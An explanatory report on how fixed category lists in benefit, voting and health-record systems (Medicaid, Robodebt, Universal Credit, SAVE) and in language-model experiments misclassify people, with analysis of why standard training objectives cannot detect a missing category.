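CMS told the affected states to stop dropping people in this way, restore their coverage from the day it ended, and repair their systems. A state that could not quickly determine which members of a household had qualified had to reinstate all of them. In New York, staff reviewed households by hand while contractors worked on a permanent repair, which the state expected early the next year.

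### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. Starting in 2015, the Department of Human Services compared the earnings recipients had reported, going back to the 2010–11 financial year, with the figures employers had given the tax office. Entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, but an employer's figure could cover a whole year.

If the figures didn't match, the department asked the recipient to go online and explain. If the recipient did not respond, could not explain the difference or agreed with the employer's figure, the system divided that figure evenly among the fortnights under review, according to the Royal Commission, a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes (quoted in barnoldlaw, 2023, a legal blog).

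Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13, correctly reporting no earnings. The system spreads her A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights.

| | 13 fortnights with work | 13 fortnights without work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual pay per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged pay per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Error | A$1,000 too low | A$1,000 too high |

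The system therefore counts A$1,000 of undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights without work, or A$13,000 altogether. The errors cancel out over the year, so comparing annual totals would not reveal a problem, but they do not cancel out in her benefits, because she claimed only in the fortnights when the average was too high. Under a simplified rule that reduced her benefit by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$200, the system would calculate an overpayment of A$400 a fortnight and a debt of A$5,200, even though she owed nothing.

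She could incur this debt even if she answered truthfully, because the system would average the annual figure whether she confirmed it online or did not reply. The outcome also depended on the dates her employer gave, because the system often averaged income over the employment period the employer had reported. If the employer had listed only the 13 fortnights she worked, the average would have been A$2,000 and she would have had no debt. Correct dates would not have protected a casual worker whose hours changed from one fortnight to the next.

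Whiteford, a professor who analysed the scheme for the Royal Commission, explained on Austaxpolicy that averaging in effect treated earnings as stable all year. This was a particularly poor assumption for students, whose academic year does not match the tax year.

Australia's Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. In his statement as prime minister, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Albanese quotes the Commission's conclusion that the scheme was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

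Officials had plenty of warning. The scheme had attracted heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), and Whiteford told ANU Reporter that he had warned about averaging in 2017. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that oversight agencies held several inquiries and that a tribunal rejected averaging in many individual cases. The government did not stop raising debts based solely on averaged income until November 2019. It settled a class action in 2020 and reduced the averaged debts to zero.

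### Universal Credit and the last day of the month

Universal Credit is a British benefit for people on low incomes, including many who work. The government calculates it for monthly assessment periods, which run from the date of the person's claim, and counts the wages received in each period. The system gets the wage figures from employers' reports to HMRC, the tax authority. If it receives no report for a period, the regulations treat the person's earnings from that job as nil.

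Danielle Johnson, who served school dinners, claimed on 31 August 2017, so each of her assessment periods began on the last day of a month. Her employer paid her £472 on the last working day of each month. When the month ended on a weekend, her wages arrived a day or two early and fell into the previous period, which could already contain a month's wages. The system then counted two months' wages in one period and none in the next, although neither her job nor her pay had changed.

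This cost her money because parents can earn a set amount, called the work allowance, before the government reduces their benefit by 63% of any further earnings. The allowance for parents in her position was £192 a month in 2018, according to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020). She could not use the allowance in a period without wages or carry it over to another period.

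| Wages counted | Deducted in first period | Deducted in second period | Total deducted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in each period | £176.40 | £176.40 | £352.80 |
| Two, then none | £473.76 | £0 | £473.76 |

Each shift therefore cost her about £121. Someone with her assessment dates, whose wages were due on the last day of the month, had four periods without wages in 2018 and so would have lost about £484. Johnson spoke of losing £500 over a year.

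The swings in payments also made it hard to pay rent. Claire Woods, one of three other mothers in the case, received £64.91 for a period with two wages and £1,281.19 for one with none. She had turned down a promotion because two of the higher wages in one period would have left her with no benefit. Her sister's Universal Credit periods began on the 15th, and she did not have the problem. The court heard that the shift might affect 85,000 claimants, although the parties did not agree on a definite number.

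Unlike the Medicaid systems, the Universal Credit software followed the regulations. A lower court had read the regulations as allowing an adjustment, but the Court of Appeal decided that they required the government to count wages when claimants received them. The four women still won, because the court found that the government had acted irrationally by not making an exception for them.

The government argued that an exception would cost too much. It had already spent £1.3 billion on the computer system and expected to spend another £1 billion. One official said that allowing changes to assessment periods would require a complete rebuild costing at least many hundreds of millions of pounds, while another put the minimum at about £7.35 million, not counting savings lost through delay. The objection to manual correction was also serious, because each case would take about an hour and a half,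 or 127,500 hours for 85,000 claimants, and staff might have to repeat the work when people changed jobs.

Lady Justice Rose did not accept that the only options were to rebuild the system or do the work manually. Weekends and bank holidays are predictable, and she thought a program could recognise two roughly equal wages in one period and move the second to the next period. The government had already amended the regulations many times, apparently without "fatally upsetting the computer". In 2012 officials had told a minister that the system might be able to flag unusual jumps in income. She found no evidence that ministers had considered the problem of wages paid early and chosen not to fix it.

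The judges accepted that a large benefit system needs simple rules, even if these are hard on some people. In their view, this case was different because the harm was frequent and predictable, served none of the benefit's aims, and even discouraged work. Lord Justice Underhill emphasised that the decision depended on these circumstances, so it does not require the government to make an exception for everyone with irregular pay.

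Better data from employers would have solved part of the problem. HMRC's guidance told employers who paid early because of a weekend to report the usual payday, and the four women accepted that this would have protected people whose contracts named the last day of the month. The guidance might not have helped those whose contracts named the last *working* day, because the early date was their correct payday.

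In October 2020 the government introduced regulations that let it move a wage to another assessment period, according to a minister's answer on Parallel Parliament. Streetguide's *Universal Credit* (2020) records that when an MP asked about compensation for past losses, the government replied that the remedy would apply to future cases.

### Citizens whom SAVE listed as noncitizens

The US Department of Homeland Security runs SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements), which officials once used mostly to check whether immigrants qualified for public benefits. In 2025 the Trump administration linked it to Social Security data and let states search it in bulk, for free, for noncitizens on their voter rolls. By January 2026 states had checked 49.5 million registrations and the department had referred about 10,000 cases to investigators, according to *Flaws in Government Tool to ID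 Noncitizen Voters* (2026).

Immigrants often get a Social Security number well before they become citizens, and their Social Security record may still list them as noncitizens afterwards. ProPublica and The Texas Tribune (2026) found that SAVE checks this record first. If the record lists a voter as a noncitizen, SAVE searches other databases, but it cannot always find the right person in them. Some of the most accurate records belong to Homeland Security itself, but searching them requires an immigration number, which states do not collect when people register to vote.

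This is the closest of the four faults to a recording error, because an up-to-date entry would correct the result. In October 2025, SAVE identified a Missouri voter as a noncitizen. When Homeland Security gained access to passport data, the voter came up as a citizen.

States made the problem worse by the way they handled uncertain results. NPR's *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters* (2025) includes an interview with Anthony Nel, who came to Texas from South Africa as a child and became a citizen as a teenager when his parents did. USCIS, the immigration agency that runs SAVE, warns that the system may be unable to confirm the citizenship of people like him. Texas nevertheless put him on a list of 2,724 "potential noncitizens", in effect treating SAVE's failure to confirm his citizenship as evidence that he was not a citizen. His county wrote to give him 30 days to provide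 proof and cancelled his registration when he did not, although he had a US passport.

This is the kind of error to expect under the closed-world assumption. Texas sent out the lists without checking further evidence it held. In Travis County, 11 of the 97 flagged voters had already shown proof of citizenship to the state agency that issues driving licences.

In Missouri, St. Louis County's list fell from 691 people to 133 after a review. Stella (2026) reports in *1 in 5 'potential noncitizens' flagged by DHS database are citizens* that, nationally, the Bipartisan Policy Center found that SAVE flagged 0.018% of the voters it checked, and that 22% of those flagged were citizens. For every million voters checked, SAVE would flag about 180, including about 40 citizens. The error rate among all voters checked is only 0.004%, which hides how unreliable a flag is. The Center thought the true share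 of citizens among those flagged was probably higher than 22%.

SAVE also finds people who should not be registered. In Denton County, Texas, 14 of the 84 flagged voters had stated on their registration forms that they were not citizens, and staff had registered them by mistake.

A USCIS spokesman told NPR that SAVE was "doing exactly what it is supposed to do". Brian Broderick, who leads the agency's verification division, acknowledged to ProPublica and the Tribune that SAVE can't always find up-to-date information on people born abroad. He argued that it only helps states verify citizenship and that states decide what to do when it can't. The Bipartisan Policy Center considers SAVE useful for confirming citizenship but thinks officials should vet every flag.

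Broderick's defence is weaker because officials have not treated a flag as an open question. Missouri told counties to temporarily bar flagged voters from voting before anyone had verified the results. Broderick has said that voters whom SAVE identifies as noncitizens are also referred to Homeland Security for possible criminal investigation.

Utah did more checking before it contacted anyone. It began with driving licence data, which left the citizenship of 71,314 of its two million voters unclear. A check against SAVE reduced that number to 8,836, and a staff review reduced it to 486. The state then sent letters, received 52 replies and confirmed one noncitizen on the rolls, who had not voted. Most people did not reply, so there could have been others, but the state had avoided asking thousands of citizens for proof.

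Homeland Security has sent corrections to at least five states. In June 2026 a federal judge blocked the overhaul of SAVE for violating privacy and voting rights, but in July another judge ordered the department to restore access for four states, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Neither ruling stopped states from investigating voters whom SAVE had already flagged.

### Who noticed, and how long it took

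| Case | Who exposed the fault | Time to a remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Medicaid | The federal regulator | About five months after reviews resumed |
| Robodebt | Recipients, their lawyers, academics and tribunals | More than four years |
| Universal Credit | Four claimants and their lawyers | Two and a half years after they went to court |
| SAVE | County election staff and voters | First corrections after about six months; errors still being found in December 2026 |

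CMS acted fastest once people began losing coverage. It could compare many states and threaten to withhold federal money from any that did not comply. But the fault may be much older than 2023. West Virginia's Medicaid commissioner, Cindy Beane, told Lieb that the state would have changed the practice "a long time ago" if it had been clear that it was against the rules. The pandemic ban on ending people's coverage would have hidden the problem for three years.

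County election staff noticed SAVE's errors quickly because they knew some of the voters. In Boone County, Missouri, the second person on the list had registered at his naturalisation ceremony, with help from a member of the clerk's staff whose initials were on the form. A state office comparing two databases would have had no reason to question that entry. This supports Kent's suspicion that clerks contribute more to record keeping than anyone realises.

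Critics had identified the fault in Robodebt within about two years, but officials kept using averaging, so the delay had little to do with detection. Better monitoring would have given officials more evidence of a problem they had already heard about.

These cases show how a poorly fitting category can harm people and how large the harm can become, but they can't be used to estimate how often it happens. Investigators and journalists chose them because something had gone badly wrong. A system that handles its categories well, or that wrongly refuses only 30 people a year, is unlikely to attract a royal commission. The totals are also uncertain for different reasons. For example, states assessed their own Medicaid systems, while the SAVE figures count only people whose citizenship someone established.

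Three of the systems used information that another agency had collected for a different purpose, either tax or Social Security. This fits Kent's argument that records become less reliable as they move away from their original use, but three well-known failures are weak evidence without a comparison to the many data transfers that cause no trouble.

### The right to contest a record

Nel could contest his record. His notice explained what was in doubt, and his county would reinstate him as soon as he showed his passport. But he had to receive the letter, open it and have the right document. In a survey that NPR cites, 7% of adult citizens in Texas did not have easy access to proof of citizenship. The county sent only one letter, and it cancelled the registrations of five people whose letters came back undeliverable.

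This kind of right is much less useful when every entry is correct. Johnson's wages, payday and claim date were all accurate, so she had nothing to correct. The government suggested that claimants ask their employers to change the payday, but two of the women had already asked and been refused. Woods closed her claim and made a new one, but she kept her old assessment period because fewer than six months had passed. The women had to go to court to challenge the rule itself.

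Medicaid recipients could ask for a hearing before they lost coverage. But if Maria's state had dropped John, it could truthfully have written in its notice that Maria had not returned the form. To object, she would have had to know that John's coverage did not depend on the form, and even some state directors had not understood that.

A successful appeal may also help only the person who brought it. Under Robodebt, the department could lose at the tribunal and keep averaging other people's income. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a system for alerting senior officials to tribunal cases that raise significant legal issues. It also recommended publishing important first-instance decisions so that other recipients and their lawyers could use them.

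The Commission also recommended that people have a clear way to seek a review of any automated decision. It said departments should explain in plain language how the automation works and make their rules and algorithms available to independent experts. An expert could see from the averaging rule, without anyone's personal file, that it fails for people who work half the year.

The cases also differ in how people are treated while a record is in question. The Commission recommended that the agency generally not pursue a debt during a review, and CMS made states restore Medicaid coverage before they had finished their repairs. Missouri did the reverse, suspending flagged voters first and checking later. The first approach protects people from harm during the delay if the agency's record is wrong, but it can also mean paying people who turn out not to qualify. The case for it is therefore strongest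 where losing the benefit or the vote would do more harm than a temporary overpayment or keeping an ineligible voter on the rolls for a few weeks.

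## Experiments on models given a fixed set of categories

Judges and commissioners could find the faults in Universal Credit and Robodebt by reading the rules. A learned system may contain no such rules, so researchers change or remove a category, keep everything else the same, and compare the results. The category can be an output the model has to choose, an input to another decision, or a label the model learns from in training. Most of the experiments below use large language models, which generate text but can also fill in a form or choose from a list.

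### Voters outside the list

Researchers who study voting or hiring often know people's names but not their race, so they use software that takes a name and outputs a guess at the person's race. In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) compared five programs built for this purpose with three language models, including Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They tested them on 19,998 voters in North Carolina, where the voter file includes self-reported race.

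Only four labels counted as usable: White, Black, Hispanic and Asian. But all four were wrong for 2,000 of the voters, who had reported other categories: 60% "Other", 26% American Indian and 14% multiracial.

| Tool | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian | No label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRU, surname only | 67% | 5% | 10% | 13% | 5% |
| WRU, surname and county | 44% | 23% | 10% | 12% | 12% |
| pyethnicity, full name | 46% | 24% | 12% | 18% | 0% |
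| Gemini 2.5 Flash, full name | 37% | 14% | 12% | 16% | 20% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, full name | 10% | 4% | 10% | 12% | 65% |

WRU uses census figures on the race of people with each surname, so it labels an American Indian voter White if the voter's surname is most common among White people. When WRU used only surnames, 71% of the labels it gave these 2,000 voters were White, as were 69% of those from another surname-only program. Adding the voter's county reduced WRU's figure to 50%, but mainly because it labelled more of the voters Black, which was also wrong.

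Haiku's missing labels were almost no help in finding voters outside the four categories. Haiku left 65% of these voters unlabelled, but it also left 68% of White voters and 75% of Black voters unlabelled, compared with 18% of Hispanic and 29% of Asian voters. Voters outside the categories made up about 13% of those Haiku left unlabelled and 10% of the whole sample.

The instructions may be partly responsible. They offered "Unknown" but not "Other", American Indian or multiracial, so a model could not indicate that a person's race was missing from the list. Haiku's blanks include the 29% of all voters for whom it answered "Unknown" and the 21% for whom it refused to classify people by race or gave an empty answer. They also include the 1% who got a label such as Middle Eastern, which the instructions allowed but Pipal and colleagues did not count.

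### Whether a blank is better than a wrong label

A blank is better for the voter if the next person or program treats it as unresolved. Texas did not do this when SAVE failed to confirm someone's citizenship. Blanks can also distort statistics about a whole group, even if every label the model gives is correct.

White voters in the sample were on average 4.3 years older than Black voters. Using Haiku's labels would have put the gap at 10.3 years. Pipal and colleagues compared the labels with the voters' own answers and found that 4.4 of the six extra years came from leaving out the voters Haiku did not label. The Black voters for whom Haiku answered "Unknown" had an average age of 55, compared with 50 for all Black voters, so those it did label were younger on average. This may be because distinctive first names are more common among younger people, but the researchers could not establish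 the reason.

Haiku did better than the other tools at measuring the gap between White and Black voters in Democratic registration. Its labels understated the gap by 36%, while the error from other tools' labels was as high as 65%. When the researchers used pyethnicity to label the people Haiku had left unlabelled, the error in the age gap almost disappeared, but the combined labels understated the registration gap by about 50%. Whether leaving people unlabelled improves a statistic therefore depends on the statistic.

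Leaving voters unlabelled also makes a model look more accurate. Haiku was correct for 89% of the four-category voters it labelled, but it labelled only half of them. Pyethnicity was correct for 90% of the same voters, and for 94% of the half it was most confident about.

The number of blanks also depended heavily on the wording of the request. In a trial with 200 voters, describing the task as academic research raised the share that Haiku labelled from 50% to 82%, but its accuracy on the labelled voters fell from 80% to 61%. Asking for "ethnic or cultural background" instead cut the share labelled to 1%. If an agency sent every blank to its staff for review, rewriting one sentence could greatly increase or reduce their workload.

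### Taking the right answer away

With exam questions, researchers can control whether the right answer is on the list. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, gave 28 language models multiple-choice questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the above". Scores fell by roughly 30–50%. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, went from 90% to 60%. Scores hardly changed when "None of the above" replaced a wrong option, so the models had trouble rejecting all the named options, not handling the phrase itself.

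In an earlier study that Tam and colleagues cite, students also did worse when "None of the above" was the right answer, with their average score falling from 61% to 42%. The models' scores fell least in mathematics, probably because a model can work out the answer first and then find that it is not listed. A benefits form rarely allows such a clear check for a missing category.

Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, made it easier for models to reject every option. They removed the correct option from 1,118 mathematics questions and told nine models to abstain if no option was right. They also told the models that they would lose a point for a wrong choice and lose nothing for abstaining. Every model still chose wrong options, at rates from 9.9% for Gemini 3.0 Flash to 52.2% for GPT-4.1-nano.

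Not knowing the answer explains only part of this. Kim and Jung also looked at questions that a model had answered correctly every time when the right option was available. After that option was removed, the models still chose a wrong one for 8.6% to 45.5% of these questions.

Changing the stated penalty from half a point to two points made little difference. Explicitly telling models what to do when no option was valid helped more. For Gemini 3.0 Flash, this cut wrong choices on previously solved questions from 31.2%, when the instructions gave only the scoring, to 9.1%. An agency that adds "none of these" to a list should therefore also explain when to use it. The penalty was only stated in the instructions, so the experiment does not show what would happen if developers trained a model with a real one.

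Software that refers only low-confidence cases to staff could miss many people whom its list of categories does not cover. *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) tested six models that answer questions about videos. When the right option was missing, the models were about as confident in a wrong one as they had been in their original answers, and they gave "None of the above" a probability close to zero.

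Training can make a model better at recognizing when no listed option is correct, but worse at answering when one is. Tam and colleagues trained a small Llama model on examples with and without a correct option. Its score rose from 29% to 58% on questions where "None of the above" was right, but fell from 64% to 55% where that option was present but wrong, presumably because the model now chose it too often. In an administrative system, the same change would move some people into "other" even though a named category fitted them.

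### "No" and "not documented"

Adding a value helps only if the model uses it consistently. In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, Murin (2026) had two OpenAI models fill in a form from discharge summaries in MIMIC-IV, a dataset from a Boston hospital. The form had 17 items, such as financial hardship and cognitive impairment. The models could answer "yes", "no" if the summary explicitly ruled the item out, or "not documented" if the summary did not mention it.

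Murin wrote three versions of the instructions for the same form. When two versions produced different answers, 68.6% of the disagreements were between "no" and "not documented", and only 1.9% were between "yes" and "no". The models were fairly consistent about what a summary reported, but not about whether to answer "no" when the summary didn't mention something.

Merging "no" with "not documented" would remove that 68.6% of the disagreements. It would also build in the closed-world assumption, because a patient nobody had asked about money would look the same as one who had said money was not a problem. Murin suggests asking separately whether the summary mentions the subject.

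The form also had a field for reasons for admission, with 47 options that included "other" and several narrower catch-all categories. Given the same summaries, the smaller model put 44% of its answers in these catch-all categories and the larger one put 26%. Switching models changed the main reason recorded for nearly half the patients, while rewording the larger model's instructions changed it for only about one in eight.

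The size of an "other" group can therefore depend on the model as well as on the patients. The larger model may have found better categories for patients, or it may have forced them into categories that did not fit. Murin measured only how stable the answers were and did not compare them with a doctor's reading, so the experiment does not show which happened.

Developers can also give a model conflicting definitions of a category, one in the general instructions and another in the description attached to a field on the form. Lin (2026), in *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt*, put correct definitions in the instructions and swapped them in the field description. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 100% to 73%, and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 53% to 7%, while GPT-5.4's hardly changed. The test used only 48 short messages and made-up category names, so the exact figures may not carry over to other tasks.

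MIMIC, for example, has two conflicting descriptions of gender. Lin's results suggest that two models given both descriptions could fill in the gender field differently, even from the same patient's notes.

### The same symptoms with a different sex

A fixed category can also be an input to a decision about something else. In *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) asked three language models what a patient should do about two weeks of constant headache, blurred vision and morning nausea. The prompts differed only in their last sentence, which gave the patient's age and, in all but one version, their sex. Each model answered each version 30 times. The table shows how often each model recommended an emergency room.

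| Patient | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 25 | 23% | 97% | 67% |
| Woman, 25 | 0% | 7% | 7% |
| Man, 38 | 33% | 100% | 93% |
| Woman, 38 | 0% | 100% | 73% |
| Sex not stated, 38 | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| Man, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Woman, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |

Wong attributes the gap to idiopathic intracranial hypertension, raised pressure in the skull with no known cause, which mainly affects women of childbearing age. On this account, the models settled on that diagnosis for young women and recommended an ordinary appointment. For men, they more often mentioned a tumour or other mass, which seemed more urgent.

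The diagnoses fit this explanation only partly. Claude named the condition in every answer about a 25-year-old man or woman, but it also listed a possible mass in 97% of its answers about the man. Gemini mentioned a mass in 87% of its answers about the 25-year-old woman and never sent her to an emergency room.

Using sex as evidence may be reasonable here, since the condition is five to nine times as common in women. Wong objects that the condition can cause permanent loss of sight, so the symptoms need urgent investigation whatever the cause. But no doctors assessed the case, so the experiment cannot show whether the models sent too few women to an emergency room or too many men. In some answers, the models recommended an urgent appointment.

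The experiment shows how much can depend on one entry in a record. If a 25-year-old transgender man had these symptoms, Claude might send him to an emergency room almost every time or almost never, depending on whether the software took "man" or "woman" from his record. Wong did not include transgender patients or give the models any information about hormones or organs, so neither answer is a safe guide to what he needs. The 30 answers also all concern the same patient, so they make the rate for this one description fairly precise but can't be used to estimate the rate for chest pain or a broken wrist.

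Leaving sex out affected the models differently. At 38, Gemini's rate was between those for a man and a woman. GPT's was higher than both, although with 30 answers its difference from the man's rate could easily be due to chance.

A developer might instead ask the model whether sex matters before letting it use the field. Liu, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Large Language Models for Healthcare*, asked six models this question for 117 diagnostic cases, changing only the gender that the instructions assigned to the model, as in "You are a female doctor". The change rarely affected whether the diagnosis was right, but Llama 3.1 8B was consistent about whether the patient's gender was relevant in only 59% of cases, compared with over 90% for GPT-4.1. Some models' answers would therefore be a poor basis for deciding when to use the field.

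### Records that are unusual but true

If a record lists a man with a cervix, a language model that summarises it might "correct" one of the entries. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) tested something similar in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*. They took facts about Czech and Slovak life, replaced some of the names and dates with false ones, and had nine models turn the data into sentences. Another language model then rated each sentence from 1 to 5 for how faithful it was to the data.

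False data lowered the average rating by only 0.049 points. With a different rating model, the drop was 0.177 points, but that model's ratings agreed less well with those of human readers. There were a few clear failures. In one, Llama 4 Scout received 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain and wrote 1620, the real date, despite instructions to keep every value.

This is mildly reassuring for software that only restates records. But many of the facts were obscure, and even the best model could tell true, false and invented ones apart only 54% of the time, compared with a third by guessing. A model's training gives it no reason to correct a date that nothing in the training contradicts, but it has probably learned a much stronger association between cervixes and women. The models also did not have to make any decisions, such as whether to approve a claim.

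Llama corrected an error when it changed the date of the battle, but if it changed the man's M to F to match his cervix, it would introduce an error, even though the new record would look more plausible than the old one.

### Pages with no correct label

Faulty categories can also enter a model through its training labels. Developers train and test document-sorting software on RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies. Each page has one of 16 labels, such as letter, memo or invoice, but the original release did not define them. Larson and Leach (2026) wrote definitions in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, and a team of seven students spent about two years checking every page.

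They found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong, for three different reasons:

| Group | Share of all pages | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 5.17% | The page fits none of the 16 categories |
| Wrong | 3.84% | A different category fits |
| Mixed | 1.49% | Two or more categories fit, including the one assigned |

"Unknown" means something different here than it did in Haiku's answer about a voter. The students could often see exactly what a page was, such as a placeholder saying that the image is not available online, but the list had no category for it.

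The unknown and mixed pages, which make up nearly two-thirds of the errors, are cases of categorical misspecification. Some of the "wrong" pages may belong with them, since nobody had defined the boundaries between categories. For example, 84% of the relabeled letters became memos. The split also depends on definitions written after the fact, and the students mostly but not always agreed with each other in a test on 1,500 pages.

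Models trained on these labels learned the mistakes. The placeholder text appears on 494 pages, 375 of which are labeled "advertisement". Larson and Leach trained 45 models on the original labels, and every one classified all 54 placeholder pages in the test data as advertisements, including 11 that had other labels. Agreement among many models trained on the same data is therefore weak evidence that a category is right.

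The best published accuracy on this dataset is 98.8%. A model that classified every page correctly would score only about 90%, because its correct answers would count as errors wherever the label was wrong. The higher score must come partly from reproducing faulty labels. It also comes partly from copying answers from the training data, which contains a duplicate or near-duplicate of about 35% of the test pages.

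Automatic searches for wrong labels are of limited use here because they typically look for cases where a trained model's prediction differs from the label. A model that has learned the same mistake will predict the same wrong label. The error rate for old tobacco documents can't be used to estimate the rate in health records, but auditors of health records could use the same three groups to count how many errors staff could correct and how many would need a different list.

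### How a model can learn a claim edit

In insurance data, the label is often the insurer's own decision to pay or deny a claim. Suppose a company trains a model on past decisions to tell clinics which claims an insurer is likely to deny. The data includes 4,040 claims for pelvic examinations. The insurer has a sex edit, a check that rejects claims for procedures that don't match the patient's recorded sex, and a few clinics got past it by adding an override code.

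| Recorded sex | Claims | Denied | Share denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 4,000 | 80 | 2% |
| M | 40 | 36 | 90% |

The model isn't given the edit. But the predictions that best match these decisions are a 2% chance of denial for a patient with an F and a 90% chance for one with an M, so training pushes the model towards them. It can then make much the same decisions as the edit without containing a rule about sex. Nevada could remove a wrong restriction by deleting a line from a table, but in the model the restriction would be spread over many numerical settings that also affect other predictions.

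Removing the sex field might not be enough, because the model can infer the recorded sex from a first name or an earlier prostate test. If the data includes override codes, the model may learn the exception too, and predict payment for a man whose claim has the code. It could also miss the pattern, since only 40 claims in a dataset of millions show it. It would then fail to warn clinics about denials that the edit was certain to cause.

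The difference between the edit and the model matters most when the insurer drops the edit, because the model will keep predicting a 90% chance of denial until its developers retrain it on newer decisions. Even retraining may not help if clinic staff respond to each warning by changing the M to an F, because the newer decisions will then include no paid claims with an M.

Developers could look for a learned edit by running every claim through the model twice, once with sex recorded as M and once as F, much as Wong did with the symptoms. A large difference between the two outputs for a pelvic examination would show that the model relies on recorded sex. Developers would still have to ask the insurer whether the rule behind the edit was in force.

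### From test questions to working agencies

None of these studies examined how a decision affected a real person. Wong's patient was invented, and the tests with missing answers used exam questions. Murin used real discharge summaries and Pipal and colleagues used real voters, but nobody's care or vote depended on the results. Many of the models were small or cheap versions, and newer ones may do better. The error rates are therefore a poor guide to how often a particular agency's system would fail, but the agency could test its system for the same failures.

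Agencies already have suitable test cases. States know which households regained Medicaid coverage in 2023, and election offices know which voters SAVE wrongly flagged as noncitizens. An agency could give a model these people's records as they stood before the correction and count how many the model would refuse, approve or send to staff.

The test should also include ordinary cases in which the categories fit, because otherwise a model that sent everyone to staff would get a perfect score. These cases would also show whether training a model to reject a bad list had made it worse at using a good one, as happened with Tam and colleagues' Llama model. The agency would then need to check what staff did with the cases they received, because the model's abstention would not help anyone if staff simply picked the nearest category to clear the queue.

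## Why a standard training objective does not notice a missing category

Training usually minimises the average loss, where the loss is a penalty for each of the model's answers on past cases. This average can be low even when the list of categories is wrong. Sometimes the data lack the information needed to distinguish people the categories do not fit, and even when the data include it, training does not reward the model for learning the difference.

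### Two patients with the same record

Suppose an insurer receives two identical claims for pelvic examinations, each for a 34-year-old patient recorded as M. One patient is a transgender man who had the examination. The other is a cisgender man who had a different examination, which the clinic billed under the wrong code. The insurer should pay the first claim and return the second.

| Symbol | Meaning | In this example |
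|---|---|---|
| z | True situation | The claim is valid or mistaken |
| c | Recorded category | M |
| x | Other data | Age, procedure, diagnosis |
| a | Decision | Pay, deny or review |
| L(a, z) | Loss from decision a when the truth is z | The cost of denying a valid claim |

A decision rule turns c and x into a. It may be one line of code or a huge neural network, but it gets the same c and x for both patients, so it has to make the same decision for both. If it decides partly at random, both patients have the same chance of each decision.

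If a share p of the claims with this c and x are valid, the expected loss from a decision is:

p × L(a, valid) + (1 − p) × L(a, mistaken)

More data improves the estimate of p. A different loss can change which decision is best, so a high enough penalty for wrongful denials would get both claims paid. But neither change can get one claim paid and the other returned, because x is the same for both patients. Separating the two claims requires adding information to x that differs between the patients, such as a testosterone prescription.

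Software that tries to detect unfamiliar cases has the same limit. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) note that a detector cannot be perfect if familiar and unfamiliar cases can produce the same input. They prove that detection can be impossible to learn even without such overlap, because any finite sample of familiar cases is consistent with infinitely many possibilities for the rest. Further assumptions, such as a minimum distance between the two kinds of case, make it learnable. A man recorded as M who has had a cervical smear may differ enough from other men for a detector to find him, but a man with a cervix who has never had any related care has the same kind of record as everyone else recorded as M.

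### Probabilities that have to add up to one

A model that predicts a category field typically calculates a score for each value on the list, then converts the scores to probabilities with a function called softmax. For a field with the values M and F, the probability of M is:

e^(score for M) / (e^(score for M) + e^(score for F))

If the scores are 2 for M and 0 for F, softmax converts them to probabilities of 88% and 12%. Scores of −5 and −7 give the same probabilities, because only the difference between the scores matters. Two very low scores might have indicated that the patient resembles neither group, but softmax discards that information. The probabilities always add up to 1, so the model can't output "neither".

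The usual loss is cross-entropy. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) defines it as minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. In practice, the "correct" label is the recorded value. If a model gives M a probability of 88%, the loss is 0.13 when the record has an M and 2.12 when it has an F. The average loss is lowest when the predictions match how often each value appears among similar records. If clerks entered F for 70% of a group of non-binary patients and M for the other 30%, the prediction with the lowest average loss for that group is 70% F and 30% M. The loss measures only how well the model predicts what clerks enter, so it does not reflect that both values are wrong for these patients.

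A prediction of 50% for each value doesn't show that a patient fits neither, because the model would give the same prediction for patients who each fit one of the two values but whose records don't indicate which. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that many detection methods confuse uncertainty about which category fits with uncertainty about whether any does. They found that image classifiers were unusually uncertain about pictures showing several objects from their list of labels, and unusually certain about many pictures of things not on the list. With thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar pictures, methods based on uncertainty also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

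A classifier can also fail to learn a difference that is plain in its input. Li and colleagues trained a model to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then showed it dogs. A detector based on the model's internal features separated the dogs from the three known classes hardly better than chance. Training had never required the model to distinguish dogs from cats, even though they look different. Larger models did better, but even with the largest model's features, any detector would have had over 5% error on a difficult test.

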